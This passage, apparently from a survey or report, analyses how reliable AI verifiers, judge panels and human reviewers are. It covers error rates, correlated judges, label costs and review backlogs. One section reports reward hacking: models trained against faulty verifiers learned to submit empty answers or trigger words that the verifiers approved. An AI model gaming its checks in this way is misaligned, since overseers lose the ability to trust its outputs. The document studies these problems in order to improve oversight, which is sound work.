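Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested a language-model verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so F = 0.336 and T = 0.838.

| Answers that are correct (p) | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 22% |

Approved answers are least reliable on the hardest tasks. When the model is right only 10% of the time, nearly four in five approved answers are wrong, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed. Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, which is about 2.5 here, so it raises odds of 1 to 9 to only 2.5 to 9. For approved answers to be 95% reliable at p = 10%, F would have to be below 0.5%.

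The table uses the same verifier error rates for easy and hard problems, which is probably too generous. Zhou and colleagues studied a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% in the hardest quarter. If T fell to 51% and F stayed at 33.6%, the last figure in the table would drop from 22% to 14%.

The same formula applies to the program that reviews the payments agent's proposals, which accepts 99% of approved payments and 20% of unapproved ones. In an ordinary batch, where 99.9% of proposals have an approval, 99.98% of the accepted payments are legitimate. But if a fraudster floods the system so that only 10% of proposals have an approval, the figure falls to about 35%.

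### Why sampling until the verifier accepts doesn't help

When the verifier rejects an answer, the user can ask the model to try again until the verifier accepts one. For a given problem, retrying makes an acceptance more likely but does not make the accepted answer more reliable.

Let s = pT + (1 − p)F be the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, and assume that attempts at the same problem are independent. The chance that attempt k is the first one accepted is (1 − s)<sup>k−1</sup>s. The chance that attempt k is both the first one accepted and correct is (1 − s)<sup>k−1</sup>pT. Dividing the second by the first cancels the factor for the earlier rejections, so the chance that the first accepted attempt is correct is pT/s for every k, the same formula as before.

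Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct answer within N attempts as

(pT/s)(1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

With the MATH-500 error rates and p = 10%, this chance is 8% for one attempt, almost 22% for ten, and never more than 22%. After 50 attempts, there is a 99.5% chance that the model has produced at least one correct answer, but the user will still usually submit a wrong one.

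When problems vary in difficulty, resampling can even make accepted answers less reliable. For example, a model might answer half of the problems correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, 71% of accepted answers are correct. If the user resamples until the verifier has accepted an answer to every problem, only 59% are correct, because a larger share of the accepted answers are to hard problems.

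Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied resampling in 2024, using unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's output) as the verifier. According to Iyengar, they found that the tests' false acceptances limited the accuracy resampling could reach, and that the best number of attempts was often small. The mixed set of problems suggests one reason. The verifier accepts 79% of first attempts at the easy problems but only 39% at the hard ones, so later acceptances come increasingly from hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. If wrong answers are harmful, the user should stop early.

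Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan also found that a model's single-attempt accuracy was strongly correlated with the tests' false acceptance rate. Iyengar checked this with 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using a more thorough set of tests to identify wrong programs. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, so an F measured on one model can't be assumed for another. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right. The programs accepted from a stronger model may still be more reliable overall, because it writes fewer wrong ones.

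If a verifier returns a score, adjusting the threshold can correct for a tendency to accept more wrong answers from larger models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models still did so.

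Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates p, T and F from a small set of labelled answers, then chooses how many attempts to make, which models to use and how much checking to do. On tasks it had not seen, some version of SPLIT always came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, always filtering software fixes through a verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one attempt, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead. SPLIT's advantage depends on labelled answers, so somebody must already have a more trustworthy way to check at least some of the work.

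### Real selectors and a perfect one

A user can generate several answers and let the verifier choose the best, instead of submitting the first one it accepts. A perfect selector would succeed whenever at least one attempt was correct. Kwok and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector choosing from all the attempts on the public leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks.

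In a smaller pool of five attempts at each task by GPT-5.5, a single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, the verifier's choice succeeded 86.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. The verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it achieved about a quarter. Three models had an average success rate of 76.1%, the verifier's choice among their attempts reached 78.2%, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%.

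The gap can be much larger when there are many attempts. Iyengar examined 128 mathematics problems with up to 10,000 attempts each by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model. At least one attempt was correct on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can be better or worse than choosing any accepted answer, depending on how reliable the highest scores are. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for answers that a single judge had accepted. The highest-scoring wrong answers are the ones the verifiers are worst at recognising, and a large pool of answers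 contains more of them.

### Measured error rates

Verifiers make very different mistakes. The table shows some of the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, with a rule-based program for comparison.

| Verifier and task | Wrong items accepted | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
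| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects nearly two in five correct answers, but at p = 10%, an answer it accepts has a 77% chance of being correct, compared with 22% for the first verifier. A user who can easily generate more attempts may prefer such a strict verifier, while a hospital with only one report to check may not. However, the wrong answers in this test were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to detect than a model's natural mistakes. The last two rows measure agreement with a panel of stronger models, so they miss any mistakes the judge shares with the panel.

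Judges are considerably better when they have a precise question to answer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no questions about long research reports and records of coding agents at work. One question was whether an agent had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of T and 1 − F, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

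On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and human annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because the reference labels came from them, with a further check only where they disagreed. Weaker judges did much worse, and one small model scored 51.6% on the research reports.

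Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can differ greatly in how often the answers they approve are correct, which is what matters most for an approval. A judge that approves 99% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of 89.5%, as does one that approves 80% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones. If 10% of all answers are correct, 35% of the answers approved by the first judge are correct, compared with 90% for the second.

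Peng and colleagues found that judges with similar scores differed in how strict they were. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict, so a customer can't assume that a judge will behave the same way on a different task. Instructions to be strict also had inconsistent effects. On coding records, they raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2.

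Features unrelated to correctness can also change a verdict, such as an answer's length, layout, tone, and position in a comparison. Kwok and colleagues guard against the effect of position by showing each attempt once in first place and once in second.

People have similar weaknesses. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 participants a model's reasoning about a moral question, in most cases with a planted error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, but only 39.4% of cases where it left out an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases with no planted error. Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% but hardly changed participants' trust in the model. Models given the same task also struggled most with omissions. A payments agent makes this kind of omission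 when it writes "approval found" but leaves out the approval's date.

### Training a model against its verifier

Developers also use learned verifiers in reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the verifier gives a reward of 1 for answers it accepts and 0 for the rest, correct answers receive an average reward of T and wrong ones F. The difference, T − F, pushes the model towards correct answers. For the language-model verifier on MATH-500, this difference is about 0.5, half that of a perfect verifier.

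If the errors are random, a smaller difference mainly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. One model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

A verifier's errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because the model can learn to cause them, as with learned verifiers in interactive proofs. For example, if the payments agent's reviewer tends to accept long explanations, the agent will learn to write them whether or not there is an approval on file.

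In a controlled experiment, Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept every answer that contained a particular word. A model trained with this verifier had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier didn't have this fault. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because the advantage was too small.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model to represent true quality and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, but true quality rose at first and then fell.

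The evidence that Gupta and Joshi assembled in 2026 shows that the problem persists with newer kinds of verifier:

- Li, Wu and Liu trained a model against a yes-or-no judge on mathematics problems. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge approved.
- Agrawal and colleagues used a step scorer to reward whole solutions, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%.
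- Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge of medical answers. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited as training went on, the share that the answers did not really meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but other judges who did not see the criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers to 78.4% of the questions.

In the last case, a more accurate judge fixed only part of the problem, because the criteria left out things that make an answer good.

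Not every fault in a verifier leads to collapse. Zhang trained a model using programming tests that accepted some wrong programs, and its rewards became inflated but its real accuracy hardly changed. For a fault to cause collapse, the model has to find outputs that exploit it and produce them often enough for training to reinforce them.

Existing defences are incomplete. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on inputs that had fooled it, which prevented the collapses, but a new search found other inputs that the retrained judge accepted 9–31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. They had to do this on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept using the word that fooled the faulty verifier.

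The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The results therefore don't show how often the problem occurs in training the largest commercial models. But they give a customer good reason to ask whether the developer trained the payments agent against the same reviewer that now approves its payments. If so, the reviewer's old error rates no longer apply, and someone needs to measure them again on the trained agent's payments, with a trustworthy check that wasn't used in training.

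### Errors made by more capable models

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) measured error verifiability, which is how well a model's written reasoning helps a rater decide whether its answer is correct. The paper found no trend towards mistakes becoming easier to spot as models improved. Such a trend would have made weak verifiers matter less.

Raters first judged each answer without seeing the reasoning. This divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly. Raters then judged the answers again with the reasoning visible, and the score is their average accuracy across the four groups. Because each group counts equally, a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is usually right.

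Across seven models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters were worse at recognising these models' wrong answers. Training a model to produce answers that people prefer could also make its wrong answers harder to recognise. For one small model, raters who saw the reasoning caught 72% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without it, but this fell to 60% after the training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers more fluent and removed signs of error.

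Part of the difference between models may also arise because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where anyone would find them harder to detect. The raters were mostly small language models, and better ones might catch more mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared these raters with 19 students on 40 mathematics problems and found moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it, so the reasoning did not help them either.

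According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhou and colleagues found that their verifier's rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model being checked became stronger. If the verifier accepts 84% of correct answers throughout and the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the share of approved answers that are correct rises from 72% to 80%. At that point approval adds almost no information, because 80% of all the model's answers are correct.

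Zhu and colleagues tried rewriting the reasoning to make errors easier to find. Making it simpler, more formal or better organised did not consistently help, but adding new information did. For mathematics, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and marked apparent errors, which raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. But Claude is also a learned verifier, and the raters could not tell which of its marks were mistaken.

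## Combining verifiers and checking the verifiers themselves

A customer who doubts one learned verifier can ask several and follow the majority. This works well if the verifiers' mistakes are independent, but language models often make the same mistakes. Someone also has to measure each verifier's error rate, which requires correct answers from a more reliable source.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

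The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. If judges err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger panel is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. For example, if each judge assesses 80% of the payments agent's proposals correctly, a majority of three judges is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of nine 98.0%. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the panel less accurate.

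The assumption most likely to fail is that the judges' errors are independent. If every judge ignores the date on an approval, they will all accept the invoice with the reused number.

The effect of correlated errors on an average is easy to calculate. If each judge's error has variance v and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the average error of n judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent judges it is v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance by the same amount:

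n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation ρ is about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes. As n grows, the effective number of votes, n<sub>eff</sub>, approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges at this correlation can't raise it above about 2.3.

The formula doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the errors coincide. Suppose that on 44% of payments all the judges reason alike and reach the same verdict, while on the rest they err independently. If each judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, ρ is 0.44. A majority of nine judges is then right 90.1% of the time, compared with 98.0% if they always erred independently. A panel of any size will be wrong on at least 8.8% of payments, because the shared verdict is wrong on 20% of the 44%.

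### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families, used as judges. In the main task, MNLI, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli calculated the number of effective votes with the same formula, taken from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, and got 2.18.

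Kohli repeated the test on two similar language tasks and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The last column shows the accuracy Kohli's simulations predicted for independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
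| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every task, but a customer would need the correct answers to know which judge was best. Unanimous verdicts were also weaker evidence than they seemed. When all nine judges gave the same verdict on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while about 0.02% would be expected from independent judges.

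Using judges from different companies reduced the correlation between them only slightly, with an average of 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of the shared "errors" on MNLI may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't explain all of them. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 22 of these fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The correlation was also highest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

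### Why a small overlap can hide a correlation

Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. This seems to conflict with Kohli's result.

Judges that are rarely wrong can make correlated mistakes even when their overlap is small. Overlap here is the number of shared mistakes divided by the number of items that at least one judge got wrong. If two judges each make 80 mistakes on 1,000 items and share 22 of them, their overlap is 22 out of 138, or 16%. Independent judges with the same error rate would share only about six mistakes, an overlap of 4%. The correlation in this example is about 0.21, which makes three such judges equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes. Adding more judges could not raise that above about 4.7. Kohli's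 judges were wrong on about 32% of the MNLI pairs, and at that rate even independent judges would have an overlap of 19%.

Peng and colleagues' judges were still less correlated than Kohli's on this measure of overlap. One reason may be that Peng and colleagues asked precise yes-or-no questions and removed ambiguous ones. They also tested newer models.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge's errors can also be correlated with those of the model it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for chance. The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure is

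(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judges then worked without an answer key to mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

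Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, replacing every judge on a panel with a more capable model could make the panel's errors more correlated.

### Weighting weak verifiers

A weighted vote gives more accurate judges more influence. If errors are independent and a judge is right with probability q whichever verdict is correct, the best weight for its vote is log(q/(1 − q)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, so it outvotes two judges that are right 70% of the time, which get 0.85 each.

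The user can sometimes estimate these accuracies without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If a judge's edge is twice its accuracy minus 1, their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. When the judges' errors are independent, the share of items on which two judges agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their edges. The three pairs therefore give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The user can calculate the best judge's edge from these three figures, as the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8.

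This method fails when judges make the same mistakes. If three judges never disagree, the calculation gives each of them an accuracy of 100%, even if they are wrong half the time.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) developed Weaver, which estimates the accuracy of several weak verifiers and uses those estimates to combine their scores. Kohli did not test Weaver, but tried other forms of weighting on the panel of nine. No stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On MNLI, a method that estimates accuracy from agreement scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority. The judges' error rates there ranged only from 28% to 36%, so they were too similar in accuracy for weighting to help much. It should help more when some verifiers are much more accurate than others.

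Adding judges can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose that half of all answers are correct and that each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. A third of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts these 70% of the time and always rejects the other wrong answers. With one judge, 79% of accepted answers are correct. A very large panel accepts nearly every correct answer but also nearly every plausible wrong one, so only 75% of the answers it accepts are correct. Iyengar proves that this decline happens when voting raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

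Asking the same judge repeatedly has a similar limit. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, because repetition can average out random variation but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

A second model can also search for faults instead of voting. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and the two models caught three of their own false claims. People can check an objection on its merits, regardless of how many models missed it. But the experiment covered one problem, Koren has not verified the resulting mathematics, and both models may have missed the same flaw.

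### Measuring a verifier's error rate

To measure a verifier's error rates, someone collects items from the intended use, obtains trusted labels of which are correct, and compares the verifier's verdicts with those labels. The false acceptance rate depends only on the wrong items, which may be scarce. If a verifier accepts 34 of 100 wrong answers, its true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 44%. If only one payment in 1,000 is unapproved, a random sample would need about 100,000 payments to include 100 unapproved ones.

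Small labelling errors can badly distort a reviewer's measured false acceptance rate. If the person labelling the batch of 9,990 approved payments and 10 unapproved ones mistakes 1% of the approved payments for unapproved, about 110 payments will be labelled "unapproved", of which about 100 are really approved. A perfect reviewer would accept those 100 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 91%.

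Good labels take a lot of skilled work. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours for 2,458 labels, or 12 minutes each. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%. Even established collections contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong, and that one study found errors in 62% of a sample of labelled database queries.

Researchers sometimes save money by using a model to produce labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 test cases for code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The study's agreement figures therefore mostly measure whether a judge agrees with another model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a small language model checked whether judges' complaints pointed to the right passages, and no person audited the scoring.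 The paper gives more weight to results that do not depend on that model.

Rewarding judges for agreeing doesn't remove the need for labels either. Koren describes peer prediction, which rewards each report by how well it predicts another person's report. Both honest and uninformative reporting can be equilibria. Reviewers of the payments agent could earn full rewards if they all flagged long invoices and ignored the approvals.

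Measuring a judge's error rates makes it possible to correct its overall score. If a judge accepts a share A of all answers, T of the correct ones and F of the wrong ones, the share of answers that are correct is (A − F)/(T − F). The MATH-500 verifier has a T of 83.8% and an F of 33.6%, so if it accepts 60% of a model's answers, about 53% are correct. If F were really 37%, the figure would be 49%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into a statistical estimate of a model's performance and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

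### How many labels a judge can save

A tester can save trusted labels by running a judge on a very large number of answers, obtaining trusted labels for a small random sample, and using the sample to correct the judge's average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

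To see why, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and 80% of the judge's verdicts are right. The judge helps most if it errs only by rejecting correct answers. Out of 100 answers, it then accepts 60, all correct, and rejects 40, half of them correct. No uncertainty remains about the accepted answers, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The remaining variance falls from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the tester needs 62.5% as many labels for the same precision. As both accuracies approach 100%, this share approaches one half.

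This calculation assumes that the tester labels a random sample and wants to know the model's average accuracy. A tester who already knew that the judge never accepted wrong answers could label only the rejected ones, which would take a quarter as many labels as working without the judge. But the tester would need labels for accepted answers to establish that the judge never accepted wrong ones.

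The limit does not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model. If a model is right half the time and a judge errs on 5% of both correct and wrong answers, the tester needs 19% as many labels. This matters for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as timetabling. The limit is most restrictive for a new model better than every available judge, which is also when trusted labels are hardest to obtain. Adding judges probably doesn't avoid the problem. Kohli presents the result on correlated panels as complementary to Dorner and colleagues' result.

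### Who verifies the verifier

The need for trusted labels leads to an old sceptical argument:

1. People should rely on a verifier only if they have good reason to think it is reliable.
2. The only good reason is that another verifier has checked it.
3. A chain of verifiers cannot go on forever, and checking in a circle proves nothing.
4. Every chain therefore ends with an unchecked verifier, so people should not rely on any of them.

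The second premise is false, because people can have other reasons to trust a verifier. One is that it is small enough to understand. Anyone who can program can read the twenty lines of code in front of the bank, and experts can study a proof assistant's kernel. They may still make mistakes, but they do not have to rely on another verifier.

People can also observe outcomes directly. The company can ask its suppliers which invoices they sent, then compare their answers with the payments the reviewer approved. This works when outcomes are visible and a mistake is tolerable, so it would not help with sabotage that nobody notices.

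Finally, people can accept a measured error rate. A small chance of error at each link may be tolerable, although the argument assumes that an unchecked link makes the whole chain worthless. If three links each have at most a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that any of them is faulty is at most 3%, even if the faults are correlated. By contrast, if three backup verifiers each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is one in a million only if their failures are independent.

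Yin calls the problem "trust recursion" and gives instrument calibration as an example of a chain of checks that ends. Each instrument is calibrated against a better one, until the chain reaches a unit fixed by definition. Yin argues that another language model cannot be that endpoint, since its errors may have the same causes as those of the model under test.

Yin's classification of verifiers illustrates the difficulty. Language models that applied it without seeing Yin's answers agreed fairly well with one another (0.77 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). Yin accepts that agreement among models shows only that they apply the procedure consistently. No independent human raters have tested the procedure.

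### What the judge was given to check

Yin traced every verification failure in four small case studies to what the verifier had been given to check rather than to its judgement. One verifier had perfect unit tests but was given the wrong subproblems, another was never given the final answer, and another checked a condition that the model under test had written. On 20 mathematics problems, the system with verification solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. Yin attributes the difference mainly to how the model split up the problems. Yin designed many of the tests and used one model family, so the studies show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

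Evidence can also be false. Yin cites a security program that lets an AI agent act only when it finds a record of the user's confirmation. The program blocked every unauthorised action in the tests while the records were intact, but when 10% of them were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Yin separately tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a set of checks for language models, by requesting fact-checking without switching on the component that performs it. The software gave no warning, and contradictory statements passed in all 30 runs.

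Missing or false evidence can also cause correlated errors. If nine judges see only the words "approval found", they will probably all accept the payment for the reused invoice number. Showing one of them the date on the approval would help more than adding a tenth judge.

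## When checking is slower than the system being checked

A verifier with the right evidence may still reach its verdict too late. The payments agent can process an invoice in two seconds, but a clerk needs about four minutes to compare it with the approvals file. Keeping up with one agent would take about 120 clerks working the same hours.

A check can also be quick to run but happen too late. The nightly comparison of the bank's ledger with the approvals file takes a computer a few minutes, but the money has already gone by the time it runs. A certificate can also describe a version that is no longer in use, for instance if an auditor finishes reviewing version 3 of the agent after the company has switched to version 5. Hiring more clerks would let the company check more payments, but it would not update the certificate.

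### How many violations a partial check lets through

If people can't check every action, they can check a random share f. Suppose that a check on an action that breaks the rules detects the violation with probability d. The chance that someone both checks a given violation and detects it is then fd, so the expected number of violations up to and including the first detected one is

1/(fd).

If clerks check 1% of payments and notice half of the unapproved ones they look at, the first unapproved payment they notice will be, on average, the 200th one made, since 1/(0.01 × 0.5) = 200. There is about a 5% chance that they miss all of the first 600.

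If violations happen at rate r and a verdict takes time L to arrive, about rL more violations happen during the wait. At 20 unapproved payments a day, a five-day delay adds 100 to the 200 expected up to the first detected violation, for a total of about 300. If the agent becomes ten times as fast and makes mistakes in the same proportion, the delay adds 1,000. The same clerks can then check only 0.1% of payments, so the expected number up to the first detected violation also rises to 2,000.

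Clerks can do better if they know where to look. If all the unapproved payments go to new suppliers, who receive a tenth of all payments, checking only those suppliers raises f for the violations from 1% to 10% and reduces the expected number from 200 to 20. But if the clerks are wrong about where the violations are, they will never find one, so they should keep some checks random. The agent must also be unable to predict which payments they will check.

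When working hours are fixed, a quicker check can be better even if it misses more. A one-minute check that catches 20% of violations finds more per hour than a four-minute check that catches 50%. However, the detection rate d is an average over different kinds of violation. If the one-minute check compares invoice numbers but not dates, d is zero for the reused-number fault, and repeating that check will never find it.

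### Review backlogs

Suppose reviewers can handle 100 changes to a company's software each day, but developers submit 120. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 50 days, 1,000 changes are waiting and a new one will wait ten days to be reviewed.

Review queues can be long even when reviewers can handle slightly more changes than arrive on average, because changes arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average change takes 1/(capacity − arrivals) days to get through review. With a capacity of 100 changes a day, that is a tenth of a day if 90 arrive daily, but one day if 99 do. When arrivals exceed capacity, reviewers can stop the backlog growing only by skipping some changes, which lowers f, or by spending less time on each, which probably lowers d.

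Both seem to have happened at a mid-sized software company where He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer got accepted. Ten months later, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

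The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The table implies that reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled. Comments are an imperfect measure of how thorough the reviews were, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

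Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by having work bypass its human reviewers, not by reviewing each change faster.

The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after submitting AI-written code. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal a security hole that nobody had noticed. The study did not measure how many faults the AI reviewers detect, so it does not show whether the company became less likely to catch them. It also covers only one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools.

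Public software projects show similar signs. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects, though it cautions that maintainers may have read some without leaving a record. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

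Reviewers may also be paying less attention to code that people write themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI.

Some developers now use AI to decide what to focus on when reviewing code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 13% had used it to choose between pull requests and 25% to choose between changes. This could raise f for the changes most likely to contain faults, but the AI's ranking then becomes part of the check.

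### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

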